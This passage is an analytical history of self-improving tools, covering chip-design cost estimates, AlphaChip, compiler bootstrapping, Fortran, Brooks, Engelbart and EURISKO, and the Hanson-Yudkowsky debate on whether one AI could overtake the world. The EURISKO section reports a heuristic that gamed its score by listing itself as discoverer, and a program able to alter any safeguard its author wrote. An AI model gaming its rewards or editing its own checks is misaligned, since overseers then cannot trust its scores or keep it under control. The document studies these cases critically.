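The chip had 3 million gates. The market-research firm Gartner/Dataquest put a designer's output at 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 91,000 in 2001, so the chip needed 750 designer-years at the 1990 rate and 33 at the 2001 rate. ITRS assumed that a designer's salary and overheads had grown by 5% a year since 1990 and the cost of design software by 3.9%. In 2001, salary, overheads and software together cost about $460,000 per designer. At that cost, designing the chip would take about $345 million at the 1990 rate and $15 million at the 2001 rate, very close to the published figures.

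The ITRS repeated the exercise for a more complex chip for portable devices in *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Design* (2007) and *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011). The table covers only hardware design.

| Year | Cost with the advances since 1993 | Cost without them | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $15 million | $342 million | 23 |
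| 2007 | $15 million | about $900 million | 60 |
| 2011 | $25.7 million | $7.7 billion | 300 |

The figure to compare with the $7.7 billion is $25.7 million. People often use $40 million instead, as in Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost*, but that includes about $14 million for software, which the $7.7 billion leaves out.

The larger costs are the actual costs multiplied by the estimated rise in output per designer, from 4,000 gates a year in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2011. They are not separate evidence of what design would have cost without better tools. The calculation also assumes that somebody would have designed the same chip at any price. At the 1990 rate, the 2011 chip would have needed more than 12,000 designer-years, and no company would have spent that much on one chip for portable devices. ITRS itself expected that without better methods, companies would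 have to put less into their chips. The $7.7 billion therefore greatly overstates what the industry saved, because it includes money that companies would never have spent.

Much of the rise in output also came from copying. In ITRS's list of advances between 1990 and 2011, reusing existing blocks of circuitry accounts for a factor of about 18, filling chips with many identical processor cores for a factor of 2, and having engineers handle a block from start to finish for a factor of 1.6. Better design software and more abstract ways of describing a chip account for the remaining factor of about 5. Doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 1,400 over the same period.

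The factor of 5 may understate what the software did, because it also made reuse easier and had to handle electrical effects that engineers could ignore on older chips. Even so, these figures suggest that design software improved far more slowly than the chips it ran on.

The inputs are uncertain too. A Japanese industry group estimated that designers in 1999 completed 360,000 gates of new circuitry a year, over six times Gartner/Dataquest's figure for that year. *DAC 2011* (2011), by the research firm Semico, reported growing dissatisfaction with the cost figures at the industry's main design conference, where several people said the data came from one company and a single design. Semico thought the data were accurate for that design but objected to applying them to the whole industry. Better data were scarce because a company that published its design costs would help competitors work out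 how far it could cut its prices.

Despite these savings, all three editions of ITRS called the cost of design the greatest threat to further progress in semiconductors. ITRS also warned of a "design productivity gap", because the number of transistors that factories could put on a chip was growing faster than engineers' ability to make good use of them.

According to the roadmap, output per designer rose by about 31% a year between 1990 and 2011, while doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years means growth of 41% a year. A company that wanted to fill each new chip with newly designed logic would have needed about 8% more designers every year, or twice as many every nine years. The 18-fold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law is consistent with this, although it also covers manufacturing.

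Companies could have responded by spending more on design tools, but the ITRS complained that they put far more money into manufacturing technology. Kahng, Lee and Li found in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* that EDA sales stayed at just over 2% of semiconductor sales for two decades.

### AlphaChip

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and that its layouts were as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google has used the system to help design its TPUs, the chips on which it trains AI models, so AI has helped lay out the hardware for later AI.

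Engineers call these blocks macros, and many of them are memories. AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time, according to *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026). It learns by reinforcement learning, meaning it tries many layouts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high scores. Because it receives the score only after placing the last macro, it needs many attempts to learn which early choices were good.

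Critics tested AlphaChip against simulated annealing, the method Intel's engineers had used for the 386, and found that the older method generally did better. AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had skipped the system's pre-training, in which it practises on other chips before starting on a new one. They said the critics had also given it much less computing power than Google had and stopped its training too early.

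The critics have since revised their study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), to meet some of these objections. They carried out pre-training and also started from the pre-trained version that Google released in August 2024. AlphaChip's defenders had pointed out that Google used it in production on blocks with over 500 macros, so the critics reported a test with 532. Simulated annealing produced shorter wiring using a fraction of the time and computing power, and it also scored better on the measure that AlphaChip is trained to improve.

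Google's use of AlphaChip shows that it makes layouts good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. The critics' result is stronger evidence on how the two methods compare because other researchers can repeat much of the work. It doesn't settle the comparison for Google's own chips, whose designs are not public.

Human layouts also remain a standard to aim for. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* proposes that AI systems learn what makes a layout good from experts' layouts, because short wires are only one consideration. The chip also needs room for all its connections and a reliable power supply.

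### AI agents and the work that remains

Newer AI agents help with chip design steps other than placing macros. They can write RTL code, run design tools, read the results and try again. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of 604 chip engineers surveyed used AI to check designs in work beyond trials or pilot projects. They used it most often to find the causes of errors, write tests and analyse test coverage. Only 9.0% described AI as broadly integrated into their checking.

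The companies that sell design software report large gains. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, cites Synopsys's claim that its agents made the production of tested RTL code up to 50 times faster. Cadence has announced gains in selected early design tasks, and Siemens has introduced agents that plan, run and debug tests. Wang warns against multiplying or directly comparing such figures, because they cover different tasks and start from different baselines. None of them measures the time from the start of a project to a finished chip.

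Writing code faster leaves checking as a bottleneck. Agents that also speed up checking would save more time, but checking is hard to hand over completely. For example, if an engineer asks an agent to change a circuit but "preserve throughput", that phrase could mean that the circuit must pass on one item at every clock tick, or only that it must keep up on average. An agent that picks the wrong meaning may write a test with the same mistake, which the faulty circuit will then pass.

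Small changes can also cause a lot of work. Editing one line of code may move components and lengthen wires elsewhere on the chip, so engineers have to check the timing again. New versions wait in a queue if agents produce them faster than engineers and computers can check them.

Engineers check chip designs carefully before manufacture because mistakes in a finished chip are expensive. Checking takes about half of project time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). A programmer can often correct a program and run it again within minutes, but a chipmaker may have to order new masks, the patterned plates that print circuits onto silicon, and then wait for the factory. In 2011, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) put the cost of a set of masks and the test hardware in the millions of dollars and manufacturing time in weeks, a wait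 that faster design software does not shorten.

Many chips still need more than one attempt. A project achieves first-silicon success when the first manufactured version of its chip is good enough for production. For about twenty years, roughly 30% of projects did so, which Siemens EDA took as a sign that checking was keeping up with more complex designs. The share fell to 24% in Siemens EDA's 2022 survey. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* reports that it was 14% in the 2024 survey, and that 75% of projects were behind schedule, compared with about two-thirds in earlier years. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* found that only 5% of projects succeeded the first time and that most were still late.

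A change in who answered the survey may explain part of the earlier fall. Siemens EDA found respondents through industry mailing lists until 2022 and through an outside recruiter from 2024, according to its *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026). This change cannot explain the drop from 14% to 5%, which happened under the new method. But that 5% is only about 16 of the 320 respondents who worked on such chips. Siemens EDA also sells software for checking chips, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

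A company that tries more ambitious chips and budgets for failures will have a lower success rate even if its design tools improve, so the fall does not mean that the tools got worse. Chips now combine more processors with more software, and faults can appear when these interact even if each part works alone. A manager at Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, without enough extra staff. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four more attempts after the first. Siemens EDA does not attribute the fall to any single factor.

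### Why nobody has measured design speed

No long-run record of chip design speed allows a fair comparison between, say, 1986 and 2026. Wang argues that the question "how many times faster?" has no definite answer unless the chips are similarly complex, the teams are similar in size, and engineers accept the results by the same standard. All three have changed. Comparing months per chip would ignore the growth in complexity, while comparing gates per designer would count gates copied from an older design as new work.

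Testing the tools themselves is easier, but in 2016 Kahng, Lee and Li knew of no long-term studies that had done this. They therefore ran three small designs through versions of one leading layout program released between 2010 and 2015. With an older manufacturing process, the 2010 version produced wiring 13% longer than the 2015 version's, and chips that used 9% more power. This is an improvement of roughly 2% a year.

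Kahng and colleagues found a much larger difference when they used a newer process, whose smaller features brought stricter layout rules. On the one design they tried, the 2010 and 2012 versions of the program left thousands of rule violations and could not produce a usable layout, while the 2015 version could. Much of the work on the program had gone into keeping it usable as chips became harder to design.

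## What did programmers gain from compilers that compile themselves?

Chip-design software, like most other software, reaches the processor through a compiler. It translates each line of readable code into simple processor instructions, such as fetching a number from memory or adding two numbers. In an example from *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, by Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), a programmer using IBM's new language Fortran could write this formula as a single statement:

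root = (−B/2 + √((B/2)² − AC)) / A

The resulting program calculated B/2 only once, although it appears twice in the formula. It also squared B/2 by multiplying it by itself, which was faster than using the general routine for powers. A compiler that looks for savings like these is called an optimising compiler.

A compiler is a program, so programmers can write it in the language it translates. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) credits Corrado Böhm with the first description of such a compiler. Böhm submitted the work as a doctoral thesis in Zurich in 1951, according to *The first compiler was implemented in itself* (2017). A compiler written in its own language cannot translate itself until something else has run it for the first time, a problem programmers solve by bootstrapping.

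### How to start a compiler that needs itself

Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote a compiler for the language Lisp at MIT around 1961. They already had a Lisp interpreter, a program that carries out another program directly instead of first translating it into machine instructions. McCarthy (1985), in *LISP 1.5 Programmers Manual*, a reprint of the 1962 manual, gives the steps:

1. Hart and Levin wrote the compiler in Lisp and used the interpreter to run it and correct its errors.
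2. They told the compiler to compile itself. This took more than five minutes on an IBM 7090, because the interpreter was still running most parts of the compiler for most of that time.
3. They punched the result onto cards in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions, so that nobody would have to repeat the slow second step.
4. Whenever they made a new system tape, they loaded the translated compiler from the cards.

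Compiled programs ran 10 to 100 times as fast as interpreted ones, and the compiler was now itself compiled. In *The First Lisp Compiler*, Olsen says the gain was so large partly because the interpreter was not especially efficient.

Programmers who have no interpreter can do the first translation by hand. Val Schorre did this in 1962 for META II, a small language for writing compilers (Long, 2018, *META II*). He wrote the META II compiler in about 30 lines of META II and translated them into instructions for a simple imaginary machine, which a real computer could imitate. When he ran this version on the original 30 lines, the output matched his translation except for one redundant instruction, which he had left out. The new version then compiled the 30 lines again and reproduced itself exactly.

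Writing a compiler in its own language was attractive mainly because it made the compiler easier to change. *The Compiler in LISP* (1959) explains that Lisp was chosen over assembly language because major changes were easier to make, and describes a plan to have version A of the compiler translate version B. MIT's programmers learned this partly through trouble with a compiler written in assembly language. According to Blair's *Structure of Lisp Compiler*, they dropped an early Lisp compiler written in Lisp because a rival written in assembly language would "obviously" be faster. After the rival's author, Robert Brayton, left the project, others had trouble maintaining his compiler, and Hart and Levin went back to Lisp.

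### Why a second round adds nothing

Because an optimising compiler makes programs faster, it may seem that compiling it with itself repeatedly should keep improving it. Suppose its author starts with only a crude compiler.

The crude compiler translates the new one into a slow program that still follows all of the new compiler's rules. The programmer uses this slow program to compile the new compiler's text again, which produces a fast program that follows the same rules. In the third round, the fast program compiles the same text by the same rules, so it produces an exact copy of itself.

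The process stops there because an optimising compiler must preserve what a program does, so a faster version of the compiler produces the same output as the slow one, only sooner. Developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this to test it. They build the compiler three times and compare the second and third versions, and a difference indicates an error.

Hart and Levin's compiler became at least ten times as fast when it compiled itself, but it produced no better instructions than before. Compiling itself again therefore brought no further gain, so the return per round, k, was zero after the first round.

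Yudkowsky considers a more generous case, in which a compiler has too many possible optimisations to search in the time available, so it settles for the best it has found. A faster compiler could search further in the same time and produce better code, including better code for itself.

Suppose the first round makes the compiler 20% faster, and the speed-up it finds is proportional to how much it searches. In the second round it searches 20% more, so it finds a speed-up of 20% × 1.2, or 24%. Both speed-ups are measured against the original compiler.

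| Round | Calculation | Total speed-up | Added in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% × 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% × 1.2 | 24% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% × 1.24 | 24.8% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 20% × 1.248 | 24.96% | 0.16% |

Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so k is 0.2. With unlimited rounds, the gains sum to g / (1 − k), which is 20% / 0.8, or 25%. The loop therefore adds at most 5 percentage points to the first gain of 20%.

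Yudkowsky calls the assumption of proportional returns unrealistic. If the first round doubled the compiler's speed, the same reasoning would give a k of 1, and the compiler would get faster without limit. This is impossible because the processor still has to carry out some minimum number of steps. Real searches also tend to find the easy savings first, so the extra 5 points are probably an overestimate.

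Compilers have improved a great deal since the 1960s because people devised new optimisations and added them to the source code, not because compilers repeatedly compiled themselves. Some compilers now also use measurements from running programs to identify the parts most worth optimising. These measurements come from outside the self-compiling loop, like the checks that let mechanics make a more accurate screw than the one they started with.

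### What Fortran saved

Compilers helped programmers mainly by letting them write less code. The first Fortran compiler, which did not compile itself, took John Backus's team at IBM about 18 person-years to build and contained some 25,000 machine instructions.

Backus (1976) recalls in *Programming in America* that before Fortran, a programmer had to fit the program and its data into a tiny memory and use every trick to justify the cost of running it. In 1954, a computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of the total cost, with half going to programmers and a quarter to computer time spent debugging.

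Many programmers doubted that a compiler could help. Earlier systems that made programming easier had slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Backus's team believed that people would reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so they put most of their work into optimisation. Users found that Fortran programs ran about as fast as handwritten ones.

Estimates of the savings come from the team's 1957 paper, Backus's talk *Automatic Programming* (1958), and George Ryckman of General Motors, whose recollections appear in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*.

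| Reported gain | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a fifth of the old coding and debugging work | The designers' expectation, which they said their own experience had confirmed | Backus and colleagues |
| Four hours of programming instead of three days | One job, with the programmer's guess at the time by hand | Backus and colleagues |
| A quarter of the old cost per debugged instruction | One company's cost records for many jobs | Backus |
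| Often a tenth of the old time from start to finish | No data given | Backus |
| A fifth to a tenth of the old coding effort | Studies at General Motors, leaving out the time spent formulating and analysing the problem | Ryckman |
| 40% of the old cost, including computer time | A large set of programs at General Motors | Ryckman |

The four-hour job is the weakest evidence. Backus and colleagues themselves warned that a single case chosen by a system's designers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness. The job was also unusual. Its 47 statements produced about 1,000 machine instructions, or about 21 per statement. The average Backus reported a year later was 7, not counting standard subroutines.

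The cost records are much better. They came from the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract and tracked its programmers' time and computer time. But the jobs done in Fortran were not the same as those done by hand, and the company belonged to IBM, which developed Fortran. Cost per instruction would also make a compiler look better if it produced unnecessarily long programs, but Backus says that Fortran and handwritten programs for the same job were about equally long.

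General Motors was a customer and had less reason to exaggerate. Ryckman was speaking some twenty years later, but he drew on studies from the time. He put the saving at five- to tenfold for coding alone, but only 2.5-fold once he counted debugging and computer time.

The saving is smaller still as a share of the total cost of solving a problem. Backus estimated that programming and debugging usually made up between half and three-quarters of that cost under the older method. If they fell to a quarter of their former cost and everything else stayed the same, the total would fall to between about 44% and 62.5% of what it had been.

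These figures exclude people who could not program before. General Motors' 15 to 20 full-time programmers were a bottleneck. Fortran let engineers there write their own programs, and within eight months it accounted for 40% of the work on the company's IBM 704. By April 1958, over half of the 26 computer centres in a survey were using Fortran for most of their problems. Ryckman adds that programs soon became larger and more complex, which made direct comparison with the old method impossible.

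Fortran also served as a research tool. John Cocke of IBM used it to simulate the control mechanism of a proposed computer, and others used it to write programs that played chess or proved theorems in geometry. Some of them told Backus that they could hardly have written such programs in machine code. Fortran thus helped people design new computers by letting them try more ideas, and this benefit did not depend on whether the compiler could compile itself.

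### Brooks's argument that tools leave the hard part

In 1986 Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, argued in the essay *No Silver Bullet* that programmers should not expect another gain like the one from languages such as Fortran. Some of the difficulty of software, he wrote, is accidental and comes from the tools, such as having to keep track of memory locations by hand. The rest is essential and comes from the job itself, which is to decide exactly what the program should do, work out how its parts fit together, and test whether that design is right.

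Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but they achieved it by removing accidental difficulty, and they could remove it only once. If accidental difficulty takes up a share a of the work, then removing all of it makes the work

1 / (1 − a)

times as productive. A share of one half gives a factor of 2. A tenfold gain requires a share of nine-tenths, and Brooks thought that by 1986 the share was well below that. He predicted that no single technique would bring a tenfold gain within ten years.

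The computer scientist David Harel replied in 1992 by imagining that Brooks had written the same essay in 1952. It would have looked foolish within a few decades, so Harel doubted that anyone could say in advance which difficulties were essential. Brooks answered that accidental difficulties had dominated in the 1950s, which was why removing them had helped so much. The Fortran figures partly support Brooks, because so much of the cost came from coding and debugging. But they don't refute Harel's deeper point that people tend to regard as essential whatever difficulties their current tools cannot remove.

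AI systems that write code from a plain description make that point much stronger. Brooks agreed with the software engineer David Parnas that "automatic programming" had always meant programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. This was true of Fortran, which IBM had presented under that name. A Fortran programmer still had to specify every step of the calculation, and the compiler only translated it.

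An AI system can start from much less. A user can ask for a booking page for a small clinic without saying what should happen when two patients choose the same time, how late a patient may cancel, or how the program should store its records. The system can propose answers to these questions, then write, test and correct the program. Much of this work is design and testing, which Brooks counted as essential, so the claim that tools can remove only accidental difficulty no longer holds. This does not refute his forecast, which covered only the ten years after 1986.

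Some of the essential difficulty remains with people. The clinic may have a reason to let certain patients double-book that general knowledge of booking pages won't reveal. Its doctors and receptionists may also disagree about what they want. AI can help with this too, by asking questions or building a trial version within minutes. Brooks recommended trial versions because clients seldom know what they need until they have used something.

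His arithmetic still applies to the remaining work. If the clinic's staff spend a fifth of the project deciding what they want and checking the result, even free and instant programming can only cut the project's cost to a fifth.

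## What became of deliberate attempts to build self-improving tools?

The feedback loops in chip design and programming were mostly by-products. Intel's engineers wanted to finish a processor, and the tools they made for it helped with the next one. Douglas Engelbart, an American electrical engineer, set out to build a loop on purpose. Around 1950 he was doing odd jobs at a government aeronautics laboratory in California. He later recalled spending his spare time there for months looking for the career that would most improve the lot of the human race.

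Engelbart decided to use computers to help people think. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, treated a person and that person's tools, concepts and methods as a single system, and proposed to redesign all of it. Engelbart expected small changes to have large effects because people build complicated skills out of simple ones, as Nielsen (2015) explains in notes on the report. For example, a writer who can move a paragraph in a second, instead of retyping the page, can try several orders for an argument and may end up planning the whole document differently.

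Engelbart planned to take the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the next ones. He wanted to start with computer programmers, since a laboratory that programmed better could build its next tools sooner. He called this the plan's "regenerative feature".

In 1963 Doug Engelbart began receiving funding for a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he thought that tools and working habits normally adapt to each other with no clear direction, and he wanted a group that would keep rebuilding both. He chose his own research team as the first test group. Its members wrote programs and reports on NLS, the system they were developing, so they encountered its faults in their daily work. Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping.

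In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He showed the mouse in public for the first time, edited text on a screen, followed links between documents (hypertext), and worked on a shared document with a colleague who appeared by video from the laboratory.

The laboratory lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Several members went to Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, including Bill English, who had built the first mouse. The mouse reached a mass market with Apple's Macintosh in 1984. The historical article *Douglas Carl Engelbart* recounts that the computer industry ignored Engelbart's larger vision but spent twenty years putting his ideas into products.

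The industry left out parts that were hard to learn. Engelbart expected people to keep one hand on the mouse and type with the other on a five-key keyboard, pressing several keys at once like a chord on a piano. Nearly everyone preferred an ordinary keyboard.

### A program that could rewrite its own rules

In Engelbart's loop, people had to notice what was wrong with a tool and build a better one. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to write a program that would do both.

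Lenat's first attempt, a program called AM, explored mathematics. He gave it about a hundred concepts from set theory and over 200 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding new ones. One heuristic was to look for extreme cases. After AM had worked out multiplication and then divisors, this led it to the numbers with only two divisors, which are the primes. But *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. It began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

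AM's heuristics were suited to sets, but by then it was working on numbers and needed new heuristics. Lenat thought a program might discover those the same way it discovered everything else. EURISKO, which he began in 1976, stored each heuristic as a record with labelled entries, like its records for mathematical concepts, so a heuristic could change other heuristics or itself.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes one cycle of this process. A heuristic called H12 had often been useful. A second heuristic was to try generalising anything that had often been useful, so the program added generalising H12 to its task list. When it reached that task, the program applied a third heuristic to H12's quick test for whether it might apply to a situation. The test had several conditions joined by "and". The third heuristic changed "and" to "or", so that any one condition would be enough, and the program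 saved the result as a new rule.

The new rule was a mistake. It passed its quick test much more often than H12 did, but under a more careful second test it applied no more often than before. EURISKO detected this, deleted the rule, and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the error. One was never to change "and" to "or" in the conditions of a heuristic. Another was never to generalise the quick test at all. Most of these heuristics were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first and a variant of the second.

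EURISKO had used its own rules to improve those rules, but it had learned only to avoid one kind of bad rule.

One new heuristic in EURISKO quickly earned a score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat eventually found that it was adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable discovery. EURISKO could change any safeguard he wrote, so he finally had to prevent it from modifying a small part of the code. He had also hoped that the program would improve the procedure that controlled its work, but its attempts always produced bugs.

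### How much of the work did Lenat do?

EURISKO's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Players spent a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships, choosing about 50 features for each ship, and then fought each other. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, along with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and tried to turn the differences between winner and loser into design rules. After about 10,000 battles, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons.

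EURISKO won the 1981 US championship, where most other players brought about twenty large ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost more ships than its opponent in each exchange of fire, but it had so many that when the opponent was down to one ship, EURISKO still had 46.

Several of EURISKO's advantages were loopholes. When a shot hit a ship's crew, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit made no difference.

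The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been enough for EURISKO to find a winning fleet in the first year. But some of its heuristics still applied, such as that the best value for a feature is usually near, but not at, an extreme, and EURISKO won again. This is the best evidence that its return per round, k, was above zero, because heuristics from one search made the next one faster.

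Lenat also took part in the loop. Every morning he looked through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong, and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

One of the fleet's oddest ships came from this collaboration. In a simulated battle, one side lost everything except a lifeboat so agile that the enemy could not hit it. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that EURISKO did not fully recognize the value of this discovery, and that Lenat made sure the tournament fleet included such a ship. The 60% is only Lenat's impression, but it suggests that a person did much of the selecting, although the loop is famous for running by itself.

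Lenat and colleagues also used EURISKO to design parts for three-dimensional chips, which have several layers of circuitry. At first it combined regions of silicon with different electrical properties, and it soon reinvented well-known devices such as the MOSFET, the standard transistor in modern chips. This did not surprise the researchers, because the language they had given the program could describe those devices in short phrases. They then switched to a simpler description, in which a device was an arrangement of equal-sized blocks, and had EURISKO search systematically, but it found little of use.

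EURISKO did much better with these blocks once it used heuristics. One that favoured symmetry led almost immediately to a device that performed two logical operations at once with only seven regions. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor of electronics, made working copies in his laboratory in April 1982. But only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the chip work took roughly ten times as many computer hours as the war game, which had taken over a thousand.

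So EURISKO could be a real research tool. But people had chosen the description that made the search work, and a device in a laboratory did not speed up the computers EURISKO ran on.

### Why EURISKO ran out of improvements

Lenat was still optimistic about EURISKO in 1983, and his article mainly explains why AM had stopped. AM made discoveries by altering small pieces of Lisp code. Many mathematical concepts take only a line or two, so a small change often produces another sensible concept. But a heuristic could take more than a page, and small changes almost always ruined it.

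To remedy this, Lenat divided each heuristic into many short entries. Over several years, this cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce useful heuristics. EURISKO learned to define some new kinds of entry itself, but Lenat did much of this work. New heuristics still came slowly. About 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics produced 11 valuable ones, and none that was both powerful and specific to sets or numbers.

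In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) gave a broader explanation, arguing that learning programs stopped short of general intelligence because they knew too little. People mostly learn things close to what they already know, often by comparing something new with something familiar. EURISKO knew only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows, so it had little to build on.

Since 1984 Lenat had been working on Cyc, a database of common knowledge that people entered by hand. It had about half a million entries in 1989. He expected it to have a hundred times as many by the end of 1994, when it would become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly on its own, partly from texts. He half-jokingly predicted that this change would come on 1 September 1994.

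That date passed, and people kept entering Cyc's knowledge by hand for decades. Other AI systems have since acquired broad knowledge from text without starting from a hand-built database. Lenat may have been right that EURISKO knew too little, but wrong about what a program needs before it can learn by reading.

Ken Haase of MIT, who rebuilt parts of AM and EURISKO, argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can use its new concepts as material for further ones. His main example is the step that took AM from sets to numbers. One heuristic looked for a standard way to write things that were alike in some respect. It took lists of the same length and replaced every item with the same mark, so any list of three things became three identical marks. Lenat recognised these rows of marks as numbers and gave them that name.

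This was AM's most important step, but the heuristic never worked again. It could detect only a few kinds of similarity between lists, and the rows of marks had too little structure for it to use. The heuristic produced one large gain and then a k of zero, like a compiler that has already compiled itself.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools all help improve one another. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools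 often help improve other tools, but he thought the resulting bursts of improvement usually end quickly. He thought no more than three in human history had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

Hanson thought that Engelbart had come closest to carrying out UberTool's plan. Engelbart understood early what computer tools would look like, and he led a skilled team that worked on them for years. Yet Hanson observes in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that these tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. He doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of tool builders and users. This reasoning gives little reason to expect a small team of AI minds to race ahead alone.

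Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to test the idea. He argued that a computer might give people a 10% advantage on some problems, but they still had to do most of the work of inventing the next tool, since a mouse can't design a better mouse. He therefore put k below 1. He wrote that the case would have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

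Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made office workers only 10% more productive than the tools of 1950 did, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant 10% as a generous estimate, and that the only gains that mattered were ones people could reinvest in making better tools.

Chip designers got a roughly fivefold gain from better software and methods, which suggests that 10% is much too low for computers in general. They could also reinvest that gain directly in better computers. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that k was below 1 does not depend on the 10% figure, and it is consistent with the chip industry's growing need for researchers.

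### Testing the two explanations

If Hanson is right, a small team with the best tools in the world should gain only a modest lead, its ideas should do better once many other people work on them, and it should take years to find out which ones are useful. All three happened with Engelbart's team. The mouse took 16 years to get from his demonstration to the Macintosh, and users kept it but rejected the five-key keyboard.

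If Yudkowsky is right, the team should also have gained only a modest lead, because its tools barely changed its members' ability to invent. The team did gain only a modest lead, so the history of Engelbart's laboratory fits both explanations. The funding cut makes this history even weaker evidence, since the cut would have ended even a promising loop. But the team had most of a decade before the cut, long enough for a very strong loop to show some effect. A record of how long the team took to build each new tool would be better evidence than its failure to dominate the industry.

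The two explanations lead to different predictions about a small team whose tools greatly improved its thinking. Hanson would expect the team to run short of the small insights that come from a large community, while Yudkowsky would expect it to find many of them itself.

EURISKO is closer to a self-improving tool, because it could change the rules it reasoned with. Yudkowsky considered it a more closed loop than either human intelligence or natural selection. He thought it ran out of improvements because it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most bad options. Hanson found it more plausible that EURISKO knew too little, which was Lenat's own explanation. If knowledge matters more than clever design, one project is less likely to gain a sudden lead by inventing a clever design.

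Both men can therefore explain both failures. Yudkowsky needs a different reason for each, since Engelbart had capable minds but a weak loop, and EURISKO had a tight loop but a weak mind. He could well be right that both a capable mind and a tight loop are necessary. But failures give little support to a theory that can explain them in either way, and neither case had the combination he thought would take off.

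Computing has advanced enormously since Engelbart's team broke up, and engineers could not design today's processors without earlier ones. One could say that the whole industry achieved what the company UberTool was meant to. This mostly supports Hanson, because the gains came over decades from many firms and a vast number of users, and no small group managed to keep them to itself. The gains also don't contradict his view of tools, since he said that they improve one another.

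The growth of computing does not show that a large community is necessary, because no small team has had tools strong enough to test whether a small team would be enough. It also does not show that k reached 1 for the industry, because the industry kept adding people and money.

### How much can one failed program prove?

Some AI researchers have concluded more broadly from programs like EURISKO that the idea of a machine improving itself without limit is a "bootstrap fallacy". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes this view as common. By then, researchers had tried for half a century to build such a machine, and every attempt had stopped at a disappointingly low level, though AM and EURISKO came closest. Hall agrees that many particular programs have such a limit, but asks whether all possible programs do.

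A single failure says little about that. Suppose someone gives equal chances to two views. On one, unlimited self-improvement is impossible, so every attempt fails. On the other it is possible but difficult, and 95% of attempts fail. After one failure, the probability of the first view rises from 50% to only

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%.

After twenty independent failures it would be 1 / (1 + 0.95²⁰), or about 74%. But the early AI programs were not independent tests, because they all ran on slow computers and contained very little knowledge of the world. If that is why they failed, twenty failures are hardly more evidence than one.

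Another reason EURISKO is weak evidence is that the same man built the program, helped select its results, and wrote most of the reports about it. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on an internet forum, complained that as far as its author knew, nobody had confirmed the results or seriously tried to. Haase had at least rebuilt parts of the program in the 1980s.

EURISKO could rewrite its own heuristics, including the ones that rewrote others, but doing so did not lead to runaway improvement. This one failure is enough to refute the claim that any program able to modify itself will improve without limit.

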